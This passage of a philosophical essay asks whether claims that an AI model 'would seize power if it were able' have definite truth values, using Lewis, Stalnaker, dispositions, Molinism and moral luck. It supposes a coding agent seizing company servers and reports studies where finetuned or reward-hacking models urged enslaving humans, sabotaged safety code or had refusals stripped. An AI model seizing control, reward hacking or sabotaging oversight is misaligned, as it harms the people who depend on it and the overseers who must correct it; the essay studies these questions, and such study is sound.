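Kocurek argues against this way of counting counterparts with an example about Venus, which ancient astronomers called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. If we say that Hesperus would be the second planet from the sun if Hesperus and Phosphorus were two planets, it shouldn't follow that Phosphorus would be the second too. But if we consider every pair of distinct counterparts of Venus, either member of a pair can count as Hesperus and the other as Phosphorus, so whatever would be true of Hesperus would also be true of Phosphorus.

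The solution comes from Lewis's later work. Lewis remarked that he might have been the first-born of a pair of twins, or the second-born. These are two possibilities within one world, because they differ only in which twin represents him. In the same way, the world with the two copies contains one possibility in which this model became the honest system and another in which it became the ruthless one. If neither possibility is closer, and Lewis was right to allow ties, it is false that the model would seize power and also false that it wouldn't. Requiring sameness of aims could break the tie if only one copy has kept the model's present aims.

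### How free is the speaker's choice?

If speakers can choose the counterpart, perhaps they can make the claim about seizing power mean whatever they like. A company thinking of its model's present aims could announce that the model would never seize power, while a campaigner thinking of the company's training methods could announce that it would. Deigan concedes that flexible counterparts risk allowing too many interpretations, including ones that no listener would arrive at.

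In *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (2017), the philosopher Adam Rieger argues more generally that counterfactuals are unsuitable for describing a reality independent of our minds, because what they hold fixed depends on people's interests. Lewis himself compared judging the similarity of worlds to judging whether Seattle resembles San Francisco more than it resembles Los Angeles, which depends on how much you care about architecture, climate or politics. Some dependence on context is harmless. To understand "I am hungry now", we only need to know who spoke and when. But the list of things that a counterfactual holds fixed can be arbitrarily complicated, and the speaker may never have settled what is on it.

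Stalnaker answered such worries by arguing that a sentence can depend on context while the proposition it expresses does not. Once the context has determined what the speaker is claiming, that claim can be true or false. Lewis thought we could call a counterfactual true if it came out true on every way of resolving its vagueness that fits the context and normal usage. In his *Postscripts to "General Semantics"*, he described the appropriate resolutions as "(under)determined" by the preceding conversation, meaning that the conversation narrows the options but may leave several.

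On Lewis's approach, if a conversation permits both versions of the power claim, the bare claim is true only when both versions are true. Neither model in the table meets this condition. A model with weak scruples would meet it if further training would leave those scruples weak.

The objection also overstates how much a speaker settles by choosing which traits to keep. Ann can decide that her own taste is what matters, but she can't decide what her taste is. Similarly, a company that says "with its present aims" is making a claim about those aims that may be false. Whether the campaigner's version is true also depends on what the company's training would produce.

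The appeal to context is much weaker for claims that people repeat outside the original conversation. Alpha and Beta both know which of them can ride, so neither needs to spell out which traits "If you were me" keeps. A newspaper reader who sees that a model "would seize power if it were able" lacks that background. A researcher can fix much of this by adding the qualifying phrase, though Rieger's point about complexity still has some force. "With its present aims" leaves unclear whether those aims include the model's dislike of deception, and in the example above, changing that dislike alone reversed the verdict.

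Choosing which traits count toward similarity also doesn't guarantee a close match. On Lewis's view, as Kocurek states it, a counterpart only has to resemble the original at least as much as anything else in its world does. If every capable system in some world is ruthless, the one whose aims are closest to a gentle model's may still be fairly ruthless. A speaker who wants to keep the present aims fixed should say so, as in the earlier wording "and still wanted what it wants now".

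### When the model's aims are uncertain

Ann knows what she likes, so "with my taste" gives Bea something definite to go on. "With its present aims" is less helpful if nobody knows what the model's aims are. The same-aims version may still be definitely true or false, but people will assume different aims and reach different verdicts. If an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model's aims would lead it to seize power once it was able, she should give the same-aims version a probability of about 30%. She might be more confident about the same-history version, since the developer has records of how it trained the model. But she would still have to predict the results of training that hasn't happened.

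The model's aims might also be unsettled, with nothing more for her to discover. As the work on personas suggested, one model can behave as a helpful assistant in most conversations and as a much nastier character in a few. If the two characters have different aims, "its present aims" could refer to either. Someone could specify "this model, as the helpful assistant", and the claim might then be definitely false. But we still wouldn't know what the nastier character would do if it were able, and it might behave very differently.

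A speaker also needs evidence of the model's aims that doesn't assume the answer. Suppose she says that the model wants power, and her evidence is that it would take power if it could. The same-aims version then amounts to saying that a system disposed to seize power when able would do so, which is true but doesn't help anyone wondering whether the model has that disposition. She could avoid this circle by looking, for example, at what the model does now in small matters where it can already take more than it should.

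## Can a model's aims be held fixed while its abilities change?

A claim about what a more capable model would do "with its present aims" describes a situation only if a model's abilities can change without its aims changing too. Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass can be fragile for years without anybody striking it. The power claim seems to imply that a model has a tendency like this, which would be triggered if the model became able to seize power.

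The simplest explanation of dispositions uses a counterfactual. Let $s$ be a stimulus, such as being struck, and $r$ a response, such as breaking. On the simple conditional analysis, $x$ is disposed to give $r$ in response to $s$ just when

$$(x \text{ undergoes } s) > (x \text{ gives } r).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and Quine as supporters of the view that saying a thing has a disposition means saying what it would do under certain conditions. If they were right, "This model is disposed to seize power when able" and "This model would seize power if it were able" make the same claim.

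### A wire that changes when you touch it

C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample in 1994, though it had circulated among philosophers for decades. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, the "electro-fink", that detects a conductor and makes the wire live on contact. The wire is dead, but it would conduct if a conductor touched it. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Then the wire is disposed to conduct, but the counterfactual that it would conduct if touched is false.

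In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis accepted the refutation and called a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when put to the test. He pointed out that the machine could be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker, if the response in question is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute somebody.

Further training could give the coding agent a desire for control or remove one it already has. If the training that made it more capable also rewarded results by any means, the agent might seize control of the servers although it has no such leaning today, just as the first wire isn't live. If the training removed an existing desire for control, the agent would leave the servers alone, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that today's agent is harmless, since somebody else might train it differently.

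This mistake is known as the conditional fallacy. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, criticised analyses that overlook what else would change if the "if" part came true. For example, somebody might propose that you ought to believe whatever you would believe if you were perfectly rational and well informed. You would then presumably believe that you were perfectly rational and well informed, but that is no reason to believe it now. Martin's wires are special cases of the same fallacy. In each, we try to find out whether something has a feature now by asking how it would behave in a situation that could itself add or remove the feature.

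Anyone who infers a hidden leaning in today's model from its successor's behaviour also makes this mistake. The counterfactual may be true, and a regulator who only wants to know what the next training run will produce can use it, but it isn't enough to show that the present model has the leaning.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the counterfactual but added a condition. He started from the idea that a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself. In his example, a sorcerer loves a fragile glass and is ready to cast a spell that would harden it the instant anything struck it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line, so Lewis thought it must be as fragile as they are. Similarly, a company could watch its model closely and resolve to retrain it at the first sign of dangerous ability. The model then wouldn't seize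 power, but it would have the same dispositions as an exact copy held by a careless company.

A glass is fragile because of some property of its own, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break. Lewis called this property the causal basis, $B$. On his analysis, $x$ is disposed to give $r$ in response to $s$ if $x$ now has some intrinsic property $B$ such that, if $x$ underwent $s$ and kept $B$ for long enough, $s$ and $B$ would together cause $x$ to give $r$. The live wire on the machine's reverse cycle meets this condition because it would conduct if it kept the property that makes it live.

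Applied to the power claim, this becomes a conditional about what would happen if the model became able and kept $B$, where $B$ is whatever in the weights gives the model its aims. We can easily imagine a glass being struck while its molecular structure stays the same. On the capability reading, though, the stimulus is a change to the same weights that contain $B$, so the repair works only if $B$ is distinct from what has to change to make the model able.

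Holding everything about the model fixed doesn't avoid the problem. Lewis considered this approach for a glass struck by a hammer and found that it holds too much fixed. If the glass's intrinsic character didn't change at all, it wouldn't bend, compress or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. Similarly, if we hold all of a model's weights fixed, it never gains the ability.

Lewis's definition also requires $s$ and $B$ to include every property of the thing itself that helps to cause the response. Otherwise, a glass with only half of what makes things fragile would count as fragile if a blow would instantly supply the other half. Today's model looks a lot like that glass, because it may have the aims but lacks the ability. If the stimulus is "the developer trains it further", the training supplies the ability, and on Lewis's definition the model isn't now disposed to seize power. If the stimulus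 is "it acquires the ability", the ability is part of the stimulus, and the model may well be disposed to seize power.

That second option can seem too generous, since nearly anything is disposed to do nearly anything once it has acquired enough new properties. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gave the example of a knife-shaped piece of butter, which can't cut wood but has the power to cut wood on condition that it turns to steel. We learn something about the butter from this "conditional power", because a round lump wouldn't cut wood even if it were steel. Similarly, we can learn something from the power claim about a model that is too weak to seize power, if its present aims would contribute to seizing power as the butter's shape would contribute to cutting wood. But we understand how the butter's shape could stay the same while its material changed, and nobody has shown that a model's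 aims could stay the same in that way while its abilities changed.

### Can a thing undo its own disposition?

The sorcerer and the electro-fink act on an object from outside, whereas honesty training changes the model's own weights. If a model has some inclination to seize power and a trained habit of backing off whenever it gets the chance, is it disposed to seize power?

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes a dispute between Randolph Clarke and Sungho Choi that bears on this question. Clarke imagines a strong man with an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is still strong, though he never lifts anything heavy. Choi replies that, by the same reasoning, aluminium is disposed to rust. It has the sort of structure that makes metals rust, but its first contact with oxygen produces a dense skin that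 protects the rest. Since aluminium plainly isn't disposed to rust, Choi concludes that a thing with built-in protection lacks the disposition.

If Choi is right, a model whose own training always stops it from seizing power has no disposition to seize power, whatever its other tendencies. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, offer a proof of a similar result. Suppose that a system has a disposition but one of its own parts always prevents the response. Then the system would not respond to the stimulus, so it never had the disposition. But the proof assumes that having a disposition guarantees the matching counterfactual, which Martin's wire was meant to disprove. They reply that actual wires don't behave like Martin's. This reply seems weak because many actual wires have circuit-breakers.

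They do helpfully suggest that when a system seems to block its own disposition, we may have attributed the disposition to the wrong thing. A battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb, but none of them can do it alone. Similarly, one of a model's personas may be disposed to seize power while the model as a whole isn't. A developer would still want to know about the persona, since further training might make it dominant.

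Kittle tries to explain why Clarke's examples and Choi's seem so different. "Disposed to break when dropped" doesn't identify a particular disposition until we specify the circumstances. A metallurgist sorting metal rods at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero will class some as disposed to break when dropped, though she would never call them breakable in her kitchen. Dispositions also differ in how reliably they must manifest. A footballer may count as disposed to score even if he scores on only 30% of his runs, and also as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20% of them. Kittle thinks ascribing two opposing dispositions is absurd only when both concern the same circumstances and both must be highly reliable.

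A model that left the servers alone in 98 of every 100 suitable situations might count as disposed to behave well by the standard we use for employees. If it took control of them in the other two, a safety researcher could reasonably call it disposed to seize power as well, because a single success might be irreversible. Kittle suggests that we set the thresholds for such labels according to why we are classifying things.

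The permanence of the protection may matter too. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, rules, and finks* (2007) argues against the view that people have dispositions to follow a rule which their other dispositions merely cover up, because some of those other dispositions are relatively permanent and belong to the people themselves. Honesty training might be less permanent. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could stop 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction in the models' internal activity, with little effect on standard tests of ability. A refusal habit that can be removed so easily looks more like packing around a fragile vase than like aluminium's protective skin.

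Choi (2019) observes in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks* that philosophers have paid less attention to the opposite case, in which a thing lacks a disposition but is constituted so that the stimulus would give it one. Suppose the coding agent only wants to finish its projects, and has never connected this with controlling the servers. A cleverer version with the same basic aim might work out that controlling the servers would help, and so come to want control. This desire would come from the agent's present aims, unlike the one that careless rewards instilled in the earlier example, so it seems right to count it when we ask what the present agent would do if it were more capable.

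### Triggers that could not occur

If the model is its weights, it could not have been more capable in itself, so the stimulus in the capability reading is impossible. C. S. Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argued in *Disposition Impossible* (2012) that a thing can have a disposition even when its triggering condition could not occur. For instance, a mathematician might be disposed to be astonished if somebody showed her how to square the circle. This seems true and fairly ordinary to say, and a colleague who knows the subject less well may not share the disposition.

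So the power claim may still describe the present model even though its trigger is impossible. But the mathematician's case is easier, because we know to rely on her knowledge of geometry and her temperament, and the impossible event changes neither before she reacts. In the power claim, the impossible event would be a change in the model itself, which could affect the aims we are relying on.

### Setting one variable and leaving the rest alone

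The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation uses the method described earlier of setting one variable by hand and working out what else changes. It offers another way of saying what stays fixed. For the power claim, a simple version is

$$\text{conduct} = g(\text{ability},\ \text{aims},\ \text{opportunity}).$$

The claim is then that the agent would seize control if we set its ability to a high value and left its aims and opportunity as they are. This avoids the conditional fallacy, because an intervention on ability must affect conduct only through ability. Further training usually isn't such an intervention. If it changes both ability and aims and the resulting system seizes control, we can't tell which change was responsible.

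For this to make sense, it has to be possible to set each variable whatever the values of the others, which Woodward calls independent fixability. Temperature and pressure fail the requirement for gas in a sealed, rigid tank. You can't raise the temperature and keep the pressure the same, so it is no use asking what the tank would do if you did. In a model, the weights fix both ability and aims. If $W_0$ is the list of present weights, we need some other list $W$ such that

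$$\text{ability}(W) \text{ is high} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{aims}(W) = \text{aims}(W_0).$$

Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It makes it plausible that some list of weights would give a model greater abilities and the same aims. But the thesis concerns which agents are possible, so such a list could exist even if no practical training method would lead to it. There could also be a great many such lists, producing models that behave differently from one another.

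Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described a similar problem in medicine. Doctors once asked how total cholesterol affects heart disease, before they understood that it includes one kind that tends to raise the risk and another that seems to lower it. The effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind rises. "Make the model more capable" is ambiguous in the same way. Adding "and leave its aims alone" removes much of the ambiguity, if training can do that.

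### What training does to conduct

The best-known evidence suggests that training often changes more than it is meant to. It comes from the insecure-code experiment mentioned earlier, which Jan Betley and colleagues released in 2025 and published in a fuller version in *Nature* in 2026. In each training example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples weren't about power or people, yet in unrelated conversations the trained models recommended that AI enslave humans. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the main questions about 20% of the time. The more capable GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time, which is the figure given earlier and the top of the range.

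Other researchers soon found the effect in other settings. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A team at OpenAI traced the change partly to an internal feature associated with a "toxic" persona, and could largely reverse it by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. The models' broader conduct was easy to shift in both directions, which suggests it would be hard to hold fixed.

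All of these experiments taught a model to do something bad, however, so it isn't very surprising that bad conduct spread. They don't show that a new skill changes a model's aims. In one of their control experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model gave hardly any misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. Because it learned to write the same code, the misalignment in the main experiment presumably came from what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

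Anthropic reported a similar contrast in November 2025, using reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Models that learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem also became more deceptive in general, and in one evaluation they tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the models cheated just as often, but their broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

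These results are encouraging for separability but fall well short of what the power claim requires. GPT-4o could almost certainly write insecure code before anyone trained it to, so the training mainly changed when it did so. Learning to cheat on tests is closer to gaining a new skill, but that skill is tiny compared with the ability to carry out a covert plan over several weeks. The finding of "little change in conduct" also covers only the questions the researchers thought to ask. Content that looks neutral can have side effects. For example, Hao and Ho's dialogues about what "I" refers to changed what the models chose in imagined shutdowns.

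### When "same aims, more ability" is definite

The idea of holding aims fixed is clearest when the new ability only changes how likely the agent is to succeed at things it has already considered, as with the employee who could hack her company's payment system. We can raise her chance of success and leave the other four numbers in the earlier formula unchanged. Those four describe her aims well enough to work out what she does, so we don't need to know how she became a better hacker. If a developer could measure something comparable in a model before and after training, it could check whether the training had changed the model's aims.

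Greater ability often reveals new options too, and "the same aims" then has a definite meaning only if the present aims rank those options. Suppose the coding agent dislikes lying to its overseers, and a more capable version notices that it could get control of the servers through a badly written contract, without lying. The dislike may rule this out if it is about deceiving people, but not if it covers only false statements. A model that has never faced such a case may have no settled attitude to it, and then two more capable systems could both have "the same aims" as the original and act differently.

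The hardest cases involve abilities that are partly aims. To seize power over any length of time, an agent has to persist through setbacks, and a developer who trains a model to work for weeks without giving up is probably also training it to care more about finishing. The speaker can decide, up to a point, whether this adds an ability or changes an aim. If she counts persistence as an ability, she has to accept that the more capable system cares more about its goals than today's model does and may behave differently as a result. If she counts it as an aim and holds it fixed, she may be describing a system that would soon give up on a takeover.

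## How have philosophers judged such claims about people?

In Plato's *Republic*, a character called Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and claims that both would behave as Gyges did. He thinks people act justly only because they can't get away with injustice. Socrates, however, holds that a just person would do right with or without the ring.

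This is an easy case because the ring changes only what its owner can get away with. His desires and scruples are the same just after he puts it on as just before, so he is like the employee whose chance of stealing safely goes up. Glaucon and Socrates disagree about what the just man would do, but neither doubts that there is an answer. The question would be harder about the same man ten years later, since a decade of unpunished theft would probably have changed him.

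### What Saul would have done

The first book of Samuel describes how David rescued the city of Keilah from the Philistines and settled there with his men. King Saul planned to besiege the city and capture him. David asked God whether Saul would come and whether the people of Keilah would hand him over, and God answered yes to both. So David left, and neither the siege nor the betrayal happened.

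Jesuit theologians relied heavily on this passage in a dispute with the Dominicans that began in the 1580s. The Jesuits held that many human actions are free, meaning that nothing logically or causally determines them, so they had to explain how God could control history. Luis de Molina answered that God knows what every possible free creature would freely do in every situation, and arranges situations in which people will freely act as He plans. He called this "middle knowledge", because it falls between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and of what is actual. Philosophers call the truths it requires "counterfactuals of freedom". Alvin Plantinga reinvented the theory in the 1970s.

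Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asked what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. A prediction can be true because the predicted event happens, but this siege never happened. David's staying might have caused Saul to attack, given everything else about the situation, but then Saul would not have been free in the Jesuits' sense. Saul's character and his intention to besiege David if he could might also make it true, but a free agent can change his mind or act out of character. So Adams thought that Saul's intentions could support only the weaker claim that he would probably have besieged the city. That was enough for David to act on, but Molina's God is supposed to know what would definitely happen. Philosophers now call this argument the grounding objection.

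Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, had already argued against settling for "probably". He thought that anyone who says Saul would probably have attacked is saying that "Saul would have attacked" is probably true, and can't also hold that nothing could make it true. Adams replied that the probability belongs inside the consequent. Let $A$ be that David stays and $C$ that Saul besieges the city. Adams accepts the first of these claims but not the second:

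$$A > (C \text{ is probable}) \qquad\qquad (A > C) \text{ is probable}$$

If David had stayed, there would definitely have been facts about Saul that made a siege likely. Adams, who rejects conditional excluded middle, sees no need for a further fact about whether Saul would have laid siege.

Molina's own explanation was that God's mind so far surpasses any created will that He knows with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Suárez rejected this, arguing that even God can't understand more about a person than there is to understand. Suárez proposed instead that each possible person has the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing else about the person explains it. Adams admitted that this view is hard to refute, but said he had no idea what such a property would be.

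Plantinga judged such claims by what happens in the possible world most like ours where the condition is true. Adams suspected that the world most like ours in which David stays in Keilah is one where Saul doesn't attack, since Israel's later history could then go much as it actually did. Yet that seems irrelevant to what Saul would have done. If we instead let similarity of character decide which world is closest, we have to give up the belief that people who would probably have acted in character might have acted out of character.

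A further problem is that God is supposed to consult these truths before deciding whom to create, so they can't depend on His decision. But on Plantinga's account they depend on which world is actual, and so partly on whom God creates. Adams could see nothing in a world where God created no free creatures that would make it more like a world where free creatures mostly choose well than like one where they mostly choose badly.

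Some defenders of middle knowledge reply that God's knowledge of the actual future is no better grounded. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, finds important differences between the two. One is that if Saul is going to attack, there will be an attack that matches the prediction. William Lane Craig has questioned whether every truth needs something in the world to make it true, but *Craig On The Grounding Objection To Middle Knowledge* (2004) argues that he has not answered the grounding objection.

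In a later version of the dispute, Adams argues that a person isn't free if the truth about what she would do is settled before she exists. Craig, in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, replies that Adams may be using "explanatory priority" in more than one sense.

Everyday examples seem to favour the Molinists. In one of Plantinga's, a corrupt mayor takes a bribe of $35,000, and it seems clear that he would also have taken $36,000. Adams agrees, but thinks this is true because the mayor actually took a bribe and the extra money would not have made him less likely to accept. Nothing similar happened at Keilah. Adams was more troubled by the example of a butcher who never sold you a pound of ground beef but surely would have if you had asked. He thought that either there was a tiny chance the butcher would have refused, or the butcher's character would have determined what he did.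 Neither answer made Adams entirely happy.

In the story of Keilah, David's decision varies while Saul's character and intentions stay the same. So even when a person doesn't change, it can be unclear whether there is a definite answer about what they would do. If Adams is right, this is because Saul is free, and anyone who thinks that character and circumstances determine our actions can avoid the problem.

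Some Molinists also allowed the person to vary. Suárez thought that God could get someone to act well by helping her to reason or by affecting her feelings, and perhaps her beliefs and desires, without determining her choice. On that view, "the situation" includes part of the person's own mind. Plantinga, by contrast, needed only the possibility that every free creature God could have made would do some wrong, whatever else God did. Adams found this implausible if there are counterfactuals of freedom, because God would have so many ways to influence people.

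### Blame for what you would have done

Philosophers who write about blame also ask what people would freely have done. Thomas Nagel argued in the 1970s that luck affects nearly everything we judge people for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes the kinds of luck he distinguished. Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, as when one of two would-be murderers hits his victim and the other misses. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and temptations you face, and constitutive luck is luck in your temperament and inclinations. Each kind seems to conflict with the idea that we deserve blame only for what we control.

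Michael Zimmerman tried in 2002 to resolve the conflict by separating what a person is responsible for from how responsible she is. A successful murderer is responsible for a death and an unsuccessful one isn't, but Zimmerman holds that they are equally to blame. He thinks the same about luck in circumstances. Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck* describes two corrupt judges who would both freely take a bribe, but only one is offered one. On Zimmerman's view, the judge who gets no offer is just as blameworthy because of what she would freely have done, although there is no bribe to blame her for.

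Hartman thinks that the judge who took the bribe is more blameworthy, and that circumstances beyond our control can affect how blameworthy we are. You can agree with him and still think the other judge is corrupt, because that judgment is about her character and not about anything she did.

The example stipulates that the second judge would take the bribe. If Adams is right and the judges are free in the Jesuits' sense, we can say only that she probably would. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of taking a bribe if offered one. Then the first judge had the same tendency as the second and happened to act on it. Anyone who wants to keep luck out of blame would presumably have to blame both judges for the tendency alone, and it would no longer matter that one of them took the money.

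Constitutive luck affects a person's temperament rather than her circumstances. Suppose a third judge would turn down a bribe only because she is timid, and a fourth because she is honest. Both owe their temperaments partly to luck. If luck in circumstances doesn't reduce blame, it is hard to see why luck in temperament should. But then we would have to blame the timid judge because she would have taken the bribe if she were bolder, and the honest judge because she would have if she were greedy. Almost anybody would do almost anything with a suitable temperament, so everyone would be about equally guilty.

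One could reply that the honest judge would no longer be herself if she were greedy, but then her guilt would depend on which of her traits are essential to her, which seems strange. One could also keep people's temperaments fixed and apply Zimmerman's reasoning only to their circumstances. That leaves constitutive luck in place, though, and *Individual Moral Responsibility and Luck* (2002) criticises opponents of moral luck for failing to deal with it.

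*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* gives a reason to treat the two kinds of luck differently. In circumstantial luck, it is a matter of luck whether the judge gets an offer, but we judge her for how she responds to it. In constitutive luck, we judge her for the same thing that depends on luck, which is her greed. We also learn nothing about how honest the judge is by imagining her greedy, as with the accountant who could have grown up to be a thief.

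### Advice from a better-informed self

Some philosophers think that what is good for you depends on what you would want if you were fully informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of this idea with cases like a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass until he learns it contains poison. This case is about as easy as the ring case, because the man wanted to stay alive all along and only his beliefs about the glass change.

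In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers what would happen if you knew much more than you do. We seem to have an ideal of seeing all the lives we might lead and knowing what it would be like to live each of them. The "ideal adviser" is the version of you who has this knowledge. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) finds two objections to the idea.

Rosati's first objection is that you may not care about what your adviser cares about. For example, the adviser can't fully understand how your friends feel when you point out their faults unless she can empathise with them. If you have no empathy, her wishes may matter as little to you as those of a chocolate-loving version of yourself would if you hated chocolate.

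The second objection is that there may be no such adviser. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity also means choosing what sort of person to become. You normally have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

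Full-information theories are supposed to change only what a person knows. If Rosati is right, this isn't possible when the information includes what very different lives are like, because taking it in would change the person. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests limiting the adviser to what the person is capable of knowing. That adviser would be closer to the person but would know less. Sarch (2010) argues against an assumption behind the first objection, that something can be good for you only if you are capable of caring about it. His reply may protect the theory, but it doesn't show that the adviser would be the same person.

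Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, is less worried about identity. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't see the point of. Galaxy Joe may not strictly be him, but Carlsmith thinks psychological continuity might be enough. He is more bothered that many different galaxy Joes are possible, depending on the order in which he learns facts, reads books and has experiences. For example, a novel that contains no falsehoods could regularly turn altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's ideal self should have read it, although anyone who had read it would think so.

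You could use your present preferences to choose a procedure for idealising yourself, but they may conflict or be mistaken. Using your idealised preferences instead is circular, and nearly any procedure could leave you approving of it. For example, if somebody brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary AI whose programmers wrote the goal of maximising paperclips into a slot in its design. We could give Clippy far more knowledge and intelligence without changing the goal in that slot. He assumes that people have no such slot, and that our values are mixed up with our beliefs and habits of reasoning. If so, we can't identify a person's values and hold them fixed while we improve everything else.

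Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, doubts that we can single out one ideal self by choosing the one most similar to the actual person. Several might tie, whether we count how many of the person's present values each one keeps or consider how strong those values are or how long she has held them. Horne's example is Greenie, who cares about her health, her relationships and, above all, the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology or an eco-terrorist, and some of these future selves would find each other repulsive.

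Unlike Adams, Carlsmith accepts that a person in a fully specified situation, with specified information and resources, would do some particular thing. But he doubts that these counterfactuals together give one answer about what the person would want under ideal conditions. He still thinks that some claims may hold for practically every way of idealizing a person. For example, none of his plausible ideal selves would spend their lives eating as many bricks as possible, so he can call that a mistake without deciding which of them is the real ideal.

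When a person's ideal selves disagree, both Horne and Carlsmith leave it to the actual person to choose which to follow. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset at the thought that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. That is a sensible way to decide whose advice to take, but it wouldn't help predict what the friend would do if he were better informed, because his refusal doesn't change what he would become.

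## Do these claims have definite truth values?

Carlsmith's ideal selves disagree with one another, and so might the more capable systems that a developer could make from today's model. Some might seize power and others not, even if all of them are equally similar to today's model. The claim that this model would seize power if it were more capable can also lack a definite truth value because nobody has settled what makes one situation closer than another, or what "this model" refers to. A speaker can settle both by saying what she means. But if equally close situations still differ, she can only describe how they differ or add more detail to the antecedent.

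### Ten courses of training

Suppose that ten further courses of training would each make the coding agent able to take control of the company's servers. They are equally likely, and for now we will count them as equally close to what actually happened. The agent takes control after seven of them and leaves the servers alone after the other three.

| Courses | Continue the present recipe? | Preserve the present values? | Agent seizes power? |
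|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 and 7 | No | No | Yes |
| 8 to 10 | No | Yes | No |

On Lewis's account, "It would seize power if it were able" and "It would not seize power if it were able" are both false, because the courses disagree. He therefore rejected conditional excluded middle, which requires one of the two to be true. His usual illustration involved no chance at all. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and nothing favours either. Lewis could still say that the agent might seize power and might not, because he defined "might" through "would":

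$$\text{if } A,\ C \text{ might be so} \quad\leftrightarrow\quad \neg(A > \neg C).$$

Stalnaker kept conditional excluded middle. In his original theory, exactly one of the ten courses is closest, so one answer is right even if we can't tell which. That is hard to believe when nothing distinguishes the candidates. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Alan Hájek gives the example of a radioactive atom that never decayed. The original theory implies that there is an exact instant at which the atom would have decayed if it had decayed at all.

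In 1981 Stalnaker allowed the choice among the candidates to be arbitrary and counted a counterfactual as true only if it was true on every choice, a method called supervaluation. Seven of the ten choices make the power claim true and three make it false, so it is neither true nor false. Yet "Either it would seize power or it wouldn't" is true, because every choice makes one half of it true. This sounds odd, but we similarly insist that a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, without being willing to say which.

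Conditional excluded middle fits the way people hear denials. If a company says "It's not true that our model would seize power if it were able", most listeners will take this to mean that the model would refrain. On Lewis's account, the company has said only that the model might refrain, which would be true even of a model that seizes power after seven courses out of ten.

### Does any chance of the opposite make "would" false?

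In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek goes further than Lewis. He argues that if coin tosses are really a matter of chance, "If it were tossed, it would land heads" is false of a coin that nobody ever tosses, because nothing settles how that toss would come out. He borrows Stalnaker's story in which somebody runs off with a coin while Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue over heads or tails. If they had already tossed it but hadn't seen the result, one of them is right. If they hadn't tossed it yet, Stalnaker says that neither is right.

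Hájek thinks that both claims in the second case are false, not indeterminate. Whether a bluish-green car is blue or green may be indeterminate. But the coin plainly might have landed tails, and Hájek finds it contradictory to accept this while leaving open that it would have landed heads. Similarly, if we know that the agent might leave the servers alone, he thinks we should deny that it would seize them.

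The same reasoning applies however small the chance is. Suppose a company has 7,000 systems, each with an independent 99.9% chance of leaving the servers alone if they all became able to take them. If 99.9% were enough for "would", we could say of each system that it would leave the servers alone. It seems to follow that none of them would seize control, by a rule known as agglomeration:

$$A > C_1 \ \text{ and } \ A > C_2 \ \text{ together entail } \ A > (C_1 \wedge C_2).$$

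But the chance that at least one system seizes control is about 99.91%, so by the same standard at least one of them would do so. Hájek makes this argument with 100 million tosses of a coin that has a one-in-a-million chance of tails. Either a high chance of an outcome isn't enough to make it true that the outcome would happen, or agglomeration is invalid. Both Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics include agglomeration.

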